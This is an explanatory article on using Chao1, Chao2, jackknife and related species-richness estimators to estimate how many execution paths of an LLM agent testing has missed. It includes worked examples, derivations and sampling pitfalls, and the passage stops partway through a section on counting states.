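# Estimating how many of an AI agent's possible execution paths testing has missed, with Chao1 and other species-richness estimators

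## The problem of estimating unseen agent behaviour

Species-richness estimators are formulas for estimating how many kinds of thing a sample has missed. Ecologists developed them for field surveys, because even years of trapping miss the rarest species. Software-testing researchers adopted them in 2018 to estimate how much of a program's behaviour the tests had not reached. In 2026, researchers proposed using them on AI agents, programs in which a language model picks the next action. An agent can carry out one task by many routes, and any finite number of tests shows only some of them. The best-known formula, Chao1, estimates a lower bound on the true number of kinds from the number observed, the number observed exactly once, and the number observed exactly twice.

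### What an agent is, and why its runs differ

A language model only produces text. An agent combines a language model with software that treats some of that text as commands. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines an agent by four components: the prompt, which holds its standing instructions; the tools it may call; the model, including its version and sampling settings; and the orchestration logic, the code that controls what happens between model calls. In each round of a loop, the code assembles a text from the user's request, the conversation so far and any retrieved documents. The model continues that text, and the code interprets the continuation as an action, such as a database query, and adds the result to the text for the next round. The loop stops when the model produces a final answer or the code reaches a limit.

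Take a customer-support agent, the running example of Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*. A customer disputes a refund on order A173. Two runs of the agent on exactly that message might go like this:

| Step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `lookup_order` for A173 | `escalate_case`, reason "refund dispute" |
| 2 | `process_refund` | final reply: a colleague will be in touch |
| 3 | `send_confirmation` | |
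| 4 | final reply: the money is on its way | |

The split can come from a single random draw. A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random in those proportions. In a toy calculation of an agent's first action, Hydari and Iqbal give `lookup_order` a probability of 0.637, `escalate_case` 0.202, `ask_clarify` 0.142 and `deny_request` 0.019. A tester who ran this agent 50 times would have a 38 per cent chance of never seeing it begin with `deny_request`.

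The probabilities depend on a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the refusal in the toy example drops to about one run in a thousand, and at 2 it rises to nearly one in twelve. Even at zero, where the software always takes the most probable token, identical requests often produce different runs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests to one model at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed because the server processes requests in batches whose size varies with its load. The size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds up numbers, and the resulting tiny rounding differences can tip a near-tie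 between two tokens. With software that removed this dependence on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

Even that fix covers only the model. A deployed agent also encounters databases that change between runs, services that time out, and memory left over from earlier conversations.

Two experiments measured how much an agent's behaviour varies when it repeats a task. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 office-type tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting. Depending on the model, ten runs of one task produced an average of 1.6 to 3.3 different sequences of tool names. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times each on 200 trivia-style questions that require several searches, and counted 2.3 to 4.2 different action sequences per ten runs. Both experiments used tools that always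 gave the same answer to the same call, so agents working with live systems probably vary more. Both also counted only the sequences that appeared in ten runs. Richness estimators address how many more would have appeared in further runs.

### Traces, paths and states

A *run* is one complete execution of the agent on one task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a "trial". A *test suite* is a collection of tasks, each of which the tester may run many times. A *trace* is the full record of a run. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) write that each step of a trace contains the model's reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action the agent took, and what the environment returned.

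Hardly any two traces are identical. In Yagubyan's data, the final replies matched word for word in under 5 per cent of cases, even where the agent had called the same tools in the same order. Counting distinct traces would therefore amount to little more than counting runs. The tester first needs a rule for which differences matter, called the *abstraction*. A *path* is a class of whole runs that the abstraction treats as the same. If the rule keeps only the tool names in order, run A follows the path `lookup_order`, `process_refund`, `send_confirmation`, and so does every other run with that sequence of calls, regardless of the reply's wording or the refund amount.

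A *state* is a class of moments that can occur in a run, such as "order found, refund not yet issued". Bhardwaj builds a state from the agent's current position in its control logic, the values of its variables and a compressed fingerprint of the recent conversation. Each run follows one path but passes through several states.

### Why nobody can simply list the paths

Free text is the most obvious obstacle. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token passage can take about 9.5 × 10^93 forms. An abstraction that ignores wording removes most of this variation, but loops still allow a very large number of paths. Yagubyan's agents had ten tools and at most ten rounds. At one call per round, that allows ten billion different ten-call sequences. Without the limit on rounds, the number of possible sequences would be infinite, since an agent can repeat the same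 search indefinitely.

Tools also fail, and a failed call may lead to a retry, a fallback or an apology. Huo and colleagues note that agents fixing issues in software projects often take more than 40 steps. If each of 40 steps made one call that could succeed or fail, there would be about 1.1 trillion patterns of success and failure. All of these could arise from a single request, and customers describe the same problem in many ways, with orders in many different conditions.

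A list of every possible sequence would be of little use, even if someone could produce it. Yagubyan's agents had ten billion sequences open to them but typically followed two or three different ones in ten runs of a task. A tester wants to know the *richness*, S, which is the number of paths that have a non-zero chance of occurring with the given tasks, model and settings. The *unseen count*, f0, is the richness minus the number of paths already seen.

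Paths can be listed when the developer writes the agent's control logic as an explicit graph, in which the model chooses only among the exits provided at each point. Suppose the support agent must begin with a lookup and may then refund, escalate, or ask the customer a question and look up again. With at most three lookups, there are six paths. Bhardwaj recommends this enumeration, up to a chosen maximum depth, for agents built with graph frameworks such as LangGraph, and treats the result as an upper bound. The actual number may be lower because the model may never take some of the permitted exits. The possible texts the model could write inside each node still cannot be listed.

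For other agents, testers have had little guidance. Huo and colleagues find no widely accepted standard for when an agent's test suite is large enough, so practitioners judge this separately for each project. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures. This is sensible for an early prototype, where each change has a large and visible effect, but the number is not based on how many paths the agent can take.

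### Corbet's butterflies

The statistical version of the problem goes back to the early 1940s. The naturalist Alexander Steven Corbet had spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya and had tabulated how often he caught each species. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2016), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, reproduce his table: he had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. Corbet asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Fisher offered an answer, published with Corbet and C. B. Williams in 1943, and in 1956 I. J. Good and G. H. Toulmin improved on it with a very simple formula, which alternately adds and subtracts the entries of the table:

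118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … − 12 + 6 = 75 new species.

The number of butterfly species caught exactly once in a survey helps indicate how many species the survey missed. Suppose a species is so rare that two years of trapping catch one specimen on average. Under the Poisson distribution, the usual formula for rare random events, the probability of catching none is 0.37, and the probability of catching exactly one is also 0.37. So for every species of that rarity caught once, there is on average another, equally rare, that the traps missed. A species common enough to be caught ten times on average has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being missed. A large number of species caught once is therefore a sign that many others were missed, while having none suggests that the survey has caught nearly every species it was likely to catch.

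The same reasoning applies to runs of an agent. Suppose two support agents are each run 50 times and each show six paths. The first agent's paths occurred 15, 11, 9, 6, 5 and 4 times. The second agent followed one path 45 times and five others once each. A report that gave only the number of observed paths would make the agents look alike, but the second very likely has more unseen paths. Paths seen once are called *singletons*, and paths seen twice are called *doubletons*. The numbers of each are written f1 and f2.

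In 1953 Good, developing an idea of Alan Turing's, showed that the chance that the next specimen belongs to a new species is roughly the number of singletons (species seen exactly once) divided by the number of specimens. *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* identifies this result as the source of the common assumption that singletons carry most of the information about undetected species. Estimating the total number of species was harder. For decades statisticians looked for a single curve to describe how individuals divide among species, and *Constructing a lower-bound estimate of the global number of insect species*, a 2026 study, describes those efforts as a failure. Ecologists turned instead to estimators that assume no particular curve, such as the one Anne Chao published in 1984. Because it assumes so little, her estimator gives only a lower bound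 when many rare species remain undetected.

Böhme (2018) brought species-richness estimation to software testing in *STADS*. He applied it to fuzzing, which tests a program with very many automatically generated inputs, by treating each input as a captured animal and the program path it triggers as its species. As with Corbet's table, the central hypothesis was that the rare behaviours a tester has found carry information about those still hidden. Related estimators were later applied to language models. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) used one to estimate knowledge that models hold but have not shown in their answers, and *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) used one to estimate the number of distinct meanings among a model's answers to a question. In March 2026 Bhardwaj proposed using Chao1 to estimate the total number of paths an agent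 could take, in order to calculate *path coverage*, the share of possible paths observed in testing.

Testers can usually run an agent far fewer times than a fuzzed program. Böhme reports that Google's fuzzing service was generating about 10 trillion inputs a day, while Bhardwaj puts the cost of a single complex agent run on a leading model at 5 to 15 dollars. Testers will therefore usually have to estimate an agent's unseen paths from tens or hundreds of runs.

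### Three questions about what testing missed

Someone who asks what a test suite has missed may want to know how many paths remain unseen, how likely the next run is to follow one of them, or whether an unseen path would cause harm. People easily confuse these questions, and a good answer to one can be a poor answer to the others.

Orlitsky and colleagues show how the number of unseen species is related to the chance of finding a new one. The chance is a prediction about one more draw, while the number is a prediction about infinitely many. Corbet asked about a case in between, a second expedition as long as the first. The further a prediction extends beyond the sample, the more it depends on assumptions. *Estimating Animal Abundance in Ground Beef Batches Assayed with Molecular Markers* uses Corbet's data as a test case and collects earlier estimates of the total number of species he was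 sampling from, which range from 719 to 1,000 depending on the model.

An agent can have more unseen paths than another and still be less likely to take one on its next run. The probability that the next draw is something new is the *missing mass*, which *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) defines separately from the number of missing species. If an agent has a thousand unseen paths, each with a probability of one in a million, its next run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking a new path. For an agent with a single unseen path of probability 0.05, the chance is 1 in 20.

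A new path may be good rather than harmful. Anthropic describes a test in which its model Opus 4.5 had to book a flight. The model found a loophole in the airline's policy, failed the test as written, and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen. On average, though, agents fail more often on tasks where their paths vary more. Mehta's agents answered 82 to 87 per cent of questions correctly where ten runs produced at most two action sequences, and 41 to 65 per cent where they produced four or more. Part of that gap comes from hard questions producing both more variety and more errors, and an average over tasks cannot show whether a particular unseen path is dangerous.

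The missing mass, the chance that the next run takes a new path, is an upper limit on the chance that the run does harm by a new path, since harmful new paths are only a subset of new paths. Böhme uses this argument to bound the risk that a program still has a vulnerability after a fuzzing campaign has found none, provided the testing tool would detect the vulnerability if it triggered one. This condition is hard to meet for an agent. If the abstraction keeps only tool names, a run that refunds ten times the right amount follows a path the tester has already seen, so no estimate of unseen paths will include it.

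## Computing Chao1 from repeated runs

To compute Chao1, a tester labels each run with its path, such as `lookup_order > process_refund > send_confirmation`, and counts how many runs share each label. Every run, including one that ends in an error, gets exactly one label. This matches the simpler of Böhme's two models for fuzzing, in which each input belongs to exactly one species.

Suppose a tester runs the customer-support agent 200 times, each time independently and under the same conditions. The runs follow 40 different paths. One path accounts for 54 of the runs, while 18 paths turn up only once. The tester then sorts the paths by how often they occurred:

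| Times the path occurred | Number of paths | Runs these paths account for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 5 or more | 9 | 146 |
| Total | 40 | 200 |

The number of singleton paths, f1, is 18, and the number of doubleton paths, f2, is 6. Entering the 12 runs from the second row as f2 is an easy mistake, and it would halve the estimated number of unseen paths.

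Chao1 adds an estimate of the unseen count to the observed number of paths. With n for the number of runs, the formula is

Chao1 = observed number + ((n − 1)/n) × f1² / (2 × f2)

and for the 200 runs it gives

40 + (199/200) × 18² / (2 × 6) = 40 + 26.9 = 66.9.

The tests have therefore missed an estimated 27 paths or more. Dividing 40 by 66.9 gives a path coverage of 60 per cent. Some software leaves out the factor (n − 1)/n, which here raises the estimate only slightly, to 67.0.

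The nine common paths affect the estimate only by counting toward the 40 observed paths. Dividing their 146 runs among them differently would not change it, as long as each path still appeared at least three times. As with Corbet's butterflies, the estimate of what the sample missed depends on the rare paths.

### Why Chao1 is a lower bound

The formula comes from an inequality that Anne Chao published in 1984 and extended in 1987. *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) gives the proof for repeated field surveys, and the proof applies directly to repeated runs.

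Let p be the probability that a single run follows a particular path. Since the runs are independent, the probability that all n of them miss the path is (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that exactly one run follows it is n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and the probability that exactly two do is ½ × n × (n − 1) × p² × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻². Adding up each of these over all S possible paths gives three expected values, written E[ ]. They are the averages a tester would get by repeating the whole 200-run experiment many times:

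E[f0] = Σ (1 − p)ⁿ

E[f1] = Σ n p (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

E[f2] = Σ ½ n (n − 1) p² (1 − p)ⁿ⁻²

A tester can observe f1 and f2 but not f0. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality connects them. For any two lists of numbers a and b, it states that

(Σ ab)² ≤ (Σ a²) × (Σ b²).

For each path, let a be the square root of (1 − p)ⁿ, and let b be p times the square root of (1 − p)ⁿ⁻². The squares of a then add up to E[f0]. The squares of b add up to 2 E[f2] / (n(n − 1)), and the products ab add up to E[f1] / n. Putting these into the inequality gives

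(E[f1] / n)² ≤ E[f0] × 2 E[f2] / (n(n − 1)),

and solving for the unseen count gives

E[f0] ≥ ((n − 1)/n) × E[f1]² / (2 E[f2]).

The right-hand side has the form of Chao's formula, but it uses the expected values of f1 and f2, which nobody knows. Chao substituted the observed f1 and f2, as Rajaraman, Chandra and colleagues (2020) point out in a shorter version of the proof in *Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator*. The guarantee therefore applies to the averages, and in any one experiment chance can still push the estimate above the true richness.

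The two sides of the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality are equal only if b is the same multiple of a for every path. Here b divided by a is p/(1 − p), so all paths must have the same probability. An agent with 100 equally likely paths would, in 200 runs, produce on average 27.1 singletons, 27.2 doubletons and 13.4 unseen paths, and the formula gives exactly the third number from the first two. Real agents' paths are far from equally likely. In the example, one path takes up more than a quarter of the runs.

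The condition is less strict than it looks. Chao, Chiu and colleagues (2017) derive the same formula from the work of Good and Turing in *Deciphering the enigma of undetected species, phylogenetic, and functional diversity*. In the running example, all unseen paths together have a probability of roughly f1/n, which is 18/200 or 9 per cent. A companion formula puts the average probability of a path seen once at 2 × f2 / ((n − 1) × f1), or 0.335 per cent. This is less than their observed frequency of 1 in 200 because some of these paths were lucky to occur at all. Paths that never occurred are presumably no more probable, on average, than paths that occurred once. If their average probability is at most 0.335 per cent, at least 26.9 of them are needed to make up the 9 per cent.

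Under this derivation, Chao1 is nearly unbiased whenever the unseen paths are about as probable as the singletons, even if the common paths differ widely in probability. For an agent, even this weaker condition is doubtful, because one unseen path may require only a timeout, while another requires a timeout, a malformed order number and an unusual choice of token in the same run.

The bound can fall far short of the true number of unseen paths. Suppose an agent has 10 common paths, 20 paths with a probability of 1 in 200 each, and 100 paths with a probability of 1 in 20,000 each. On average, 200 runs will miss 106 of the 130 paths. The expected counts are 8.4 singletons and 3.7 doubletons, which give an estimate of only 9.4 unseen paths. The estimate is so low because the 100 very rare paths contribute about one singleton between them and almost no doubletons. A tester would report path coverage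 of just over 70 per cent when the true figure is 18 per cent.

Chao1 tends to be too low, so the estimated coverage, which is the observed number divided by Chao1, tends to be too high. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies Chao1 to collections of music, therefore interprets an estimated coverage of 0.5 as meaning that the collection contains at most half of what exists. The 60 per cent in the running example likewise means "at most about 60 per cent", before allowing for chance.

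### When few paths occur twice

The formula divides by f2, so it breaks down when no path has occurred exactly twice. In that case Chao and Colwell use

Chao1 = observed number + ((n − 1)/n) × f1 × (f1 − 1) / 2.

The two agents described earlier each showed six paths in 50 runs. One followed a single path 45 times and five others once each, so f1 = 5 and f2 = 0, and its Chao1 estimate is 6 + 0.98 × 10 = 15.8 paths. The other had no singletons, so its estimate stays at 6.

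A third version, the bias-corrected form, works for any value of f2:

Bias-corrected Chao1 = observed number + ((n − 1)/n) × f1 × (f1 − 1) / (2 × (f2 + 1)).

For the 200 runs, the corrected form gives 61.7, about five paths fewer than the classic form. The correction reduces the upward bias that comes from using observed counts instead of expected ones. Suppose f1 varies between experiments like a Poisson count with an average of 18. Its square then averages 342, but the inequality uses 18², which is 324. The product f1 × (f1 − 1) averages exactly 324. Dividing by f2 also inflates the average, because experiments with unusually few doubletons produce very large estimates. Dividing by f2 + 1 removes most of that inflation. The correction doesn't adjust for unequal probabilities, so the result is still an estimate of a lower bound.

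Software differs in which form it uses. mothur, a program for analysing microbial sequences, uses the bias-corrected form without the factor (n − 1)/n and would return 61.9. The Python library scikit-bio, in Debian's copy of *_chao1.py*, uses the classic form only if the user turns off bias correction and the data contain both singletons and doubletons. Readers comparing two published estimates should first check that both use the same form.

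With six doubletons, the choice between the classic and bias-corrected forms makes a modest difference. With one doubleton and everything else unchanged, the classic form would give 201 paths and the bias-corrected form 116. A gap that large is a sign that the data cannot support a precise estimate, and more runs would help more than choosing the formula carefully.

Every version of Chao1 can give a misleading result when a sample has no singletons, because the estimate then equals the observed number of paths and coverage appears to be 100 per cent. *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (2025), which applies Chao1 to logs of business processes, warns that this can happen by chance in a small sample and recommends enlarging it. For an agent that follows the same path in all of five runs, the estimate would be one path, even though a second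 path with a probability of 30 per cent has a one-in-six chance of not appearing in five runs.

At the other extreme, every run follows a different path. Then f1 equals n, f2 is zero, and the estimate depends only on the number of runs. The formula gives 50.5 paths for 10 runs and about 20,000 for 200 runs. A tester can learn almost nothing from such an estimate except that the abstraction is too fine for the sample.

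### Variance and interval

Chao1 depends on a few small counts, so a single run can change the estimate by several paths. If one of the 54 runs on the most common path had instead repeated a singleton, f1 would be 17 and f2 would be 7, and the estimate would fall from 66.9 to 60.5. If one of the runs on a doubleton had instead followed the most common path, f1 would be 19 and f2 would be 5, and the estimate would rise to 75.9.

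Chao's variance formula measures this uncertainty. Writing A for (n − 1)/n and r for f1/f2, it is

variance = f2 × (¼ A² r⁴ + A² r³ + ½ A r²).

In the running example, r is 3, so the variance is 6 × (20.05 + 26.73 + 4.48), or about 307.5, and the standard error is its square root, 17.5. The variance includes a term in r⁴, so the uncertainty grows very quickly when singletons far outnumber doubletons.

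The usual recipe for a 95 per cent interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would give 32.5 to 101.2. The lower end is impossible, since the tester has already seen 40 paths. Chao's solution is to treat the logarithm of the estimated unseen count as normally distributed. With U for that count, here 26.9, the tester first computes a factor

R = exp(1.96 × √ln(1 + variance/U²)),

which comes to 3.21. The interval then runs from 40 + U/R to 40 + U × R, or from about 48 to 126 paths. It cannot fall below the observed number, and it extends much further upwards than downwards. In terms of path coverage, it corresponds to a range from 83 per cent down to 32 per cent. A bare "60 per cent" conceals a great deal of uncertainty.

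Chao and Colwell describe this as a confidence interval for S, the true richness, but that is accurate only where Chao1 is nearly unbiased. Otherwise the interval shows how much the estimated bound would vary between experiments, and the true number may lie far outside it. In the constructed case with 130 paths, putting the expected counts into the formulas gives an interval of about 26 to 68, and the true number is nearly twice the upper end. A tester should therefore read "48 to 126" as a range for the lower bound and never present 126 as the maximum number of paths.

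Readers can check their code for these formulas against a published result. Chao, Chiu and colleagues analyse a survey of 1,794 trees at the edges of forest fragments in Brazil, which recorded 319 species, 110 of them seen once and 48 seen twice. The formulas above reproduce their estimate of 445 species and their interval of 396 to 525.

Checking one package's results against another's is worth the few minutes it takes. Colling (2026), in *Richness Estimation and Completeness*, a guide to a package for the statistical language R, compares the package with an established one on the same data. Both give a Chao1 of 117.03, but the standard error is 3.00 in the guide's package and 3.32 in the established one. Colling suggests that any remaining difference comes from conventions about intervals. The more likely cause is the variance formula printed in the guide, which has ¼ where Chao's has ½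 in the r² term. Changing the ¼ to ½ gives 3.32, the same as the established package.

### The jackknife and the improved Chao estimator

The jackknife is the main alternative to Chao1. It is a general method for reducing the bias of an estimate by recomputing it with part of the data left out. *Jackknife Estimator of Species Richness with S-PLUS* mentions that, for species richness, the method reduces to a short formula, so no recomputing is needed.

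Suppose the tester deletes one of the 200 runs. The number of observed paths drops by one if that run was the only one on its path, and otherwise stays the same. Since 18 of the 200 runs were alone on their paths, the average over all possible deletions is 40 − 18/200 = 39.91 paths. Going from 199 runs to 200 therefore added 0.09 paths on average. The first-order jackknife assumes that the number of missing paths shrinks in proportion to 1/n. On that assumption, a gain of 0.09 at the last step means that 199 × 0.09 = 17.9 paths are still missing. In general,

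first-order jackknife = observed number + ((n − 1)/n) × f1,

which gives 57.9 for the running example. The second-order jackknife also considers deletions of two runs and allows for a further term in 1/n²:

second-order jackknife = observed number + ((2n − 3)/n) × f1 − ((n − 2)²/(n(n − 1))) × f2.

This gives 69.8. For large n, the two formulas are close to "observed plus f1" and "observed plus 2 × f1 minus f2".

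Neither formula divides by a small count, so the jackknife estimates are steadier than Chao1. *Reachable Coverage*, by Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, reports that they also had the smallest bias of the seven estimators tested in its fuzzing experiments. The theory behind the jackknife is weaker. The probability of missing a given path in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls exponentially with n, and there is no particular reason why the total over all paths should follow 1/n. The jackknife estimates may also be either above or below the true number of paths.

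The jackknife estimates also have upper limits. Because f1 cannot exceed the number of observed paths, the first-order estimate is always less than twice that number, and the second-order estimate is always less than three times it. A tester who uses the first-order version will therefore always estimate path coverage at above 50 per cent, even if the tests have barely explored the agent's behaviour.

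The improved Chao estimator, which Chiu and colleagues introduced in 2014, keeps the lower bound and tries to raise it. Chao1 falls short when unseen paths are rarer than singletons. The numbers of paths seen three and four times, f3 and f4, contain some information about how large that shortfall is. Adapted from the version that Chao and Colwell give, the formula for runs is

improved Chao1 = Chao1 + ((n − 3)/(4n)) × (f3/f4) × (f1 − ((n − 3)/(2(n − 1))) × f2 × f3/f4),

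with the last bracket set to zero if it is negative. In the running example f3 is 4 and f4 is 3, so the addition is 4.6 and the estimate becomes 71.5. The result is never lower than Chao1, and it remains a lower bound in theory. Its weakness is the ratio of two small counts. With f3 at 1 instead of 4, the addition would shrink to 1.4. With f4 at zero the ratio does not exist, and Colling's package falls back on plain Chao1.

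Chao and Colwell describe a family of bounds, due to Puig and Kokonendji, that includes one built directly from f1, f2 and f3. They report a proof that the original combination of f1 and f2 gives the highest bound in the family under a broad class of models. In the running example, the bound from f1, f2 and f3 is only 48.9.

| Estimator | Counts used | Estimated paths | Implied path coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
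| First-order jackknife | f1 | 57.9 | 69% |
| Bias-corrected Chao1 | f1, f2 | 61.7 | 65% |
| Chao1 | f1, f2 | 66.9 | 60% |
| Second-order jackknife | f1, f2 | 69.8 | 57% |
| Improved Chao1 | f1 to f4 | 71.5 | 56% |

All five estimates lie well within the interval of 48 to 126, so on these data the choice of estimator creates less uncertainty than the small number of rare paths does. The estimates' agreement is only weak evidence that any of them is right, because they all depend on the same 18 singletons and would miss the same very rare paths.

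Colling tried them on a simulated community of 120 species, using a sample of 2,000 individuals that contained 113 of the species. Chao1 gave 117.0, the improved version 117.3, and the first- and second-order jackknife 123.9 and 120.1. The second-order jackknife came closest, but this was a single simulated sample and far more complete than most agent tests. When Colling cut the sample to 250 individuals, close to the size of the running example, the observed number averaged 68 and Chao1 averaged 99, so Chao1 accounted for about 60 per cent of the species the sample had missed.

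Rajaraman and colleagues analyze the worst-case error of a Chao1 variant that divides f1² by 2 × (f2 + 1). They assume that every path has a probability of at least 1/k, though few testers could confidently give a k for their agent. Once the number of runs, n, exceeds k, the variant's worst-case squared error is lower than that of counting the observed paths, by a factor that grows with the fourth power of n/k. With far fewer than k runs, its worst-case error is hardly better than that of counting.

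*Estimating Species Richness* (2011) advises against estimating the total by plotting the number of distinct paths against the number of runs, fitting a curve and reading off where it levels out. Two curves can fit the same data equally well and level out at drastically different heights, and the method has consistently done worse than others in comparisons.

Chao1 has an advantage for figures that others will rely on, because its error is known to be on the low side on average. A tester can report "at least about 67 paths" and justify the words "at least", which the jackknife does not allow. *Knowing when to stop* (2025), a study of catalogues of Gregorian chant, chose Chao1 partly because a low estimate reduces the risk of overstating what further cataloguing would bring. The worse mistake for a cataloguer is to keep working for nothing, but a tester deciding whether to release an agent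 usually has more to fear from stopping too early, which a low estimate makes more likely. A low coverage figure from Chao1 is therefore a good reason to keep testing, but a high one is a much weaker reason to stop.

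## Collecting runs the estimators can use

The proof that Chao1 is a lower bound gave each path a single probability, p, and used (1 − p)ⁿ as the chance of missing that path in n runs. That step is valid only if the runs are independent, p stays the same throughout, and all the runs come from one population of tasks. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, describe the equivalent assumption for fuzzing, that the tool draws every input at random, with replacement, from a single space of possible inputs. They caution that the estimators' assumptions may be unreasonable for real programs. These assumptions are at least as doubtful for agents, and the formula gives no indication when they fail.

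### Independence, fixed probabilities and one population

Two runs are independent if someone who knew every path's probability could not predict the second run any better after seeing the first. Many test set-ups break independence by using a response cache, which saves money by storing the model's response to each request and returning it when the same request recurs. Suppose a tester makes 100 fresh runs, in which 20 paths occur once, and the cache then replays all 100. Every path in the log of 200 runs now occurs an even number of times, so there are no singletons and Chao1 estimates that no paths are unseen. A fixed random seed can have the same effect. Prompt caching, which model providers offer to cut costs, does not cause this problem, because it reuses only the computation for the repeated opening of a prompt and the model still samples new tokens.

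Memory carried from one run to the next also breaks independence. Suppose the tester runs the support agent 200 times on order A173 against one live copy of the order database. The first run issues the refund, and the other 199 find the order already refunded. The path `lookup_order`, `process_refund`, `send_confirmation` then appears only once, as if it were rare, although it may be the usual path for a fresh order. To prevent this, the tester can restore the database and clear the agent's memory before every run. But if the deployed agent keeps its memory between conversations, clearing it would remove behaviour the tester wants to study, so the tester should treat a whole series of conversations, starting from an empty memory, as a single draw.

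Path probabilities can change when the model does. Bhardwaj gives the example of an agent that routes 93 per cent of support tickets correctly on Monday and 71 per cent on Wednesday because the provider silently updated the model. Suppose the old and new versions each have 30 equally likely paths, 10 of which they share. A tester who makes 100 runs before the update and 100 after it will get an estimate of about 50 paths. That is the right total for the two versions together, but the agent now in service has only 30. Testers can reduce the problem by requesting a dated model version where the provider offers one, recording the version in every trace, and analysing the runs separately if the version changes. Mixing the order of the tasks also helps, because testers who finish all the runs of one task before starting the next can't separate the effect of a model change from a difference between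 tasks.

The third assumption is that the test tasks are representative of the requests the estimate is meant to cover. An estimate from a hand-picked suite applies only to the tasks in that suite, in the proportions in which the tester ran them. Anthropic advises starting with tasks drawn from real failures, which produces a suite full of difficult cases. Such a suite is useful for finding faults but unlike an ordinary day's requests. If refund disputes make up half the suite but 2 per cent of real traffic, the missing mass in testing may be very different from the missing mass in service. If the suite contains no cancellations, paths that occur only in cancellations have no chance of appearing in the test runs.

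### Ten tasks with twenty repeats each

Suppose a tester runs each task in a ten-task suite 20 times. The agent has four equally likely paths on each task, and no two tasks share a path, so the suite has 40 paths. The chance that 20 runs of a task miss a particular path is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent, and the tester has an 88 per cent chance of seeing all 40. On average, the 200 runs contain 0.8 singletons and 2.7 doubletons. Pooling the runs into one sample gives a Chao1 estimate of almost exactly 40, which is correct for these ten tasks.

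Now suppose the tester drew the ten tasks at random from customers' requests and wants to know about requests in general. The 200 runs contain only ten independent draws from that population, because all 20 repeats of a task use the same request. The *sampling unit*, the thing the tester draws independently, is now the task with all its repeats.

Chao2 is the version of Chao1 for such data. It uses the same formula with t, the number of sampling units, in place of n, and f1 and f2 count the paths that occurred in exactly one unit and in exactly two, however often they occurred within each. If the tester has seen all 40 paths, each of them occurred in one task only. So f1 is 40, f2 is 0, and the form of the formula for f2 = 0 gives

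40 + (9/10) × 40 × 39 / 2 = 742.

| Sampling unit | Number of units | f1 | f2 | Estimate | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 200 | 0.8 on average | 2.7 on average | about 40 | these ten tasks |
| Task with its repeats | 10 | 40 | 0 | 742 | the requests from which the tester drew the ten tasks |

The estimate of 742 follows mechanically from the absence of any overlap between tasks and should not be reported as a finding. If each kind of customer request has four paths of its own, the true number is 4,000 for 1,000 kinds of request and four million for a million kinds. A random draw of ten tasks would very probably look the same in both cases, so it contains almost no information about the total. It can still be used to predict how many new paths one more random task will reveal. By the reasoning of Good and Turing, the expected number is about f1/t, which here is four.

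If the tester had hand-picked the ten tasks, even the 742 would have no population to refer to.

The same calculation becomes informative when tasks share paths. Suppose the tester uses a coarser abstraction and finds 12 distinct paths across the ten tasks, five of them in only one task and three in exactly two. Chao2 then gives an estimate of 15.8 paths for requests in general.

A tester who can make 200 runs and wants to know about requests in general would do better to draw 200 requests at random and run each once. Run and request are then the same sampling unit, so Chao1 applies directly. However, the tester can't tell from these runs how much of the variety in paths comes from the agent and how much from the requests.

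That design works only because the requests are a random draw. Suppose instead that the 200 tasks are a fixed suite, again with four separate paths per task, and that the tester wants an estimate for the suite alone. The suite has 800 paths. With one run per task, no path can occur twice, so f2 must be zero and the formula returns about 20,000. That is 25 times too high, although the formula is supposed to give a lower bound. The guarantee fails because its proof requires each path to have the same chance of occurring in every run, and here each path can occur in only one of the 200. For a fixed suite, the tester needs to run every task several times.

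### Counting states with Chao2

One run can visit several states, so for states Böhme provides a second model, the *Bernoulli product model*, in which one input can belong to several species at once. For example, a single input can execute many statements, expose more than one bug and pass through many program states. The data form a table with a row for each state and a column for each sampling unit, and each cell records only whether the state occurred in that unit.

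Here are five runs of the support agent:

| State | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Runs with this state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order found, no refund yet | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Refund issued | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Waiting for the customer's answer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Case escalated | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Order lookup timed out | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Waiting for a manager's approval | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

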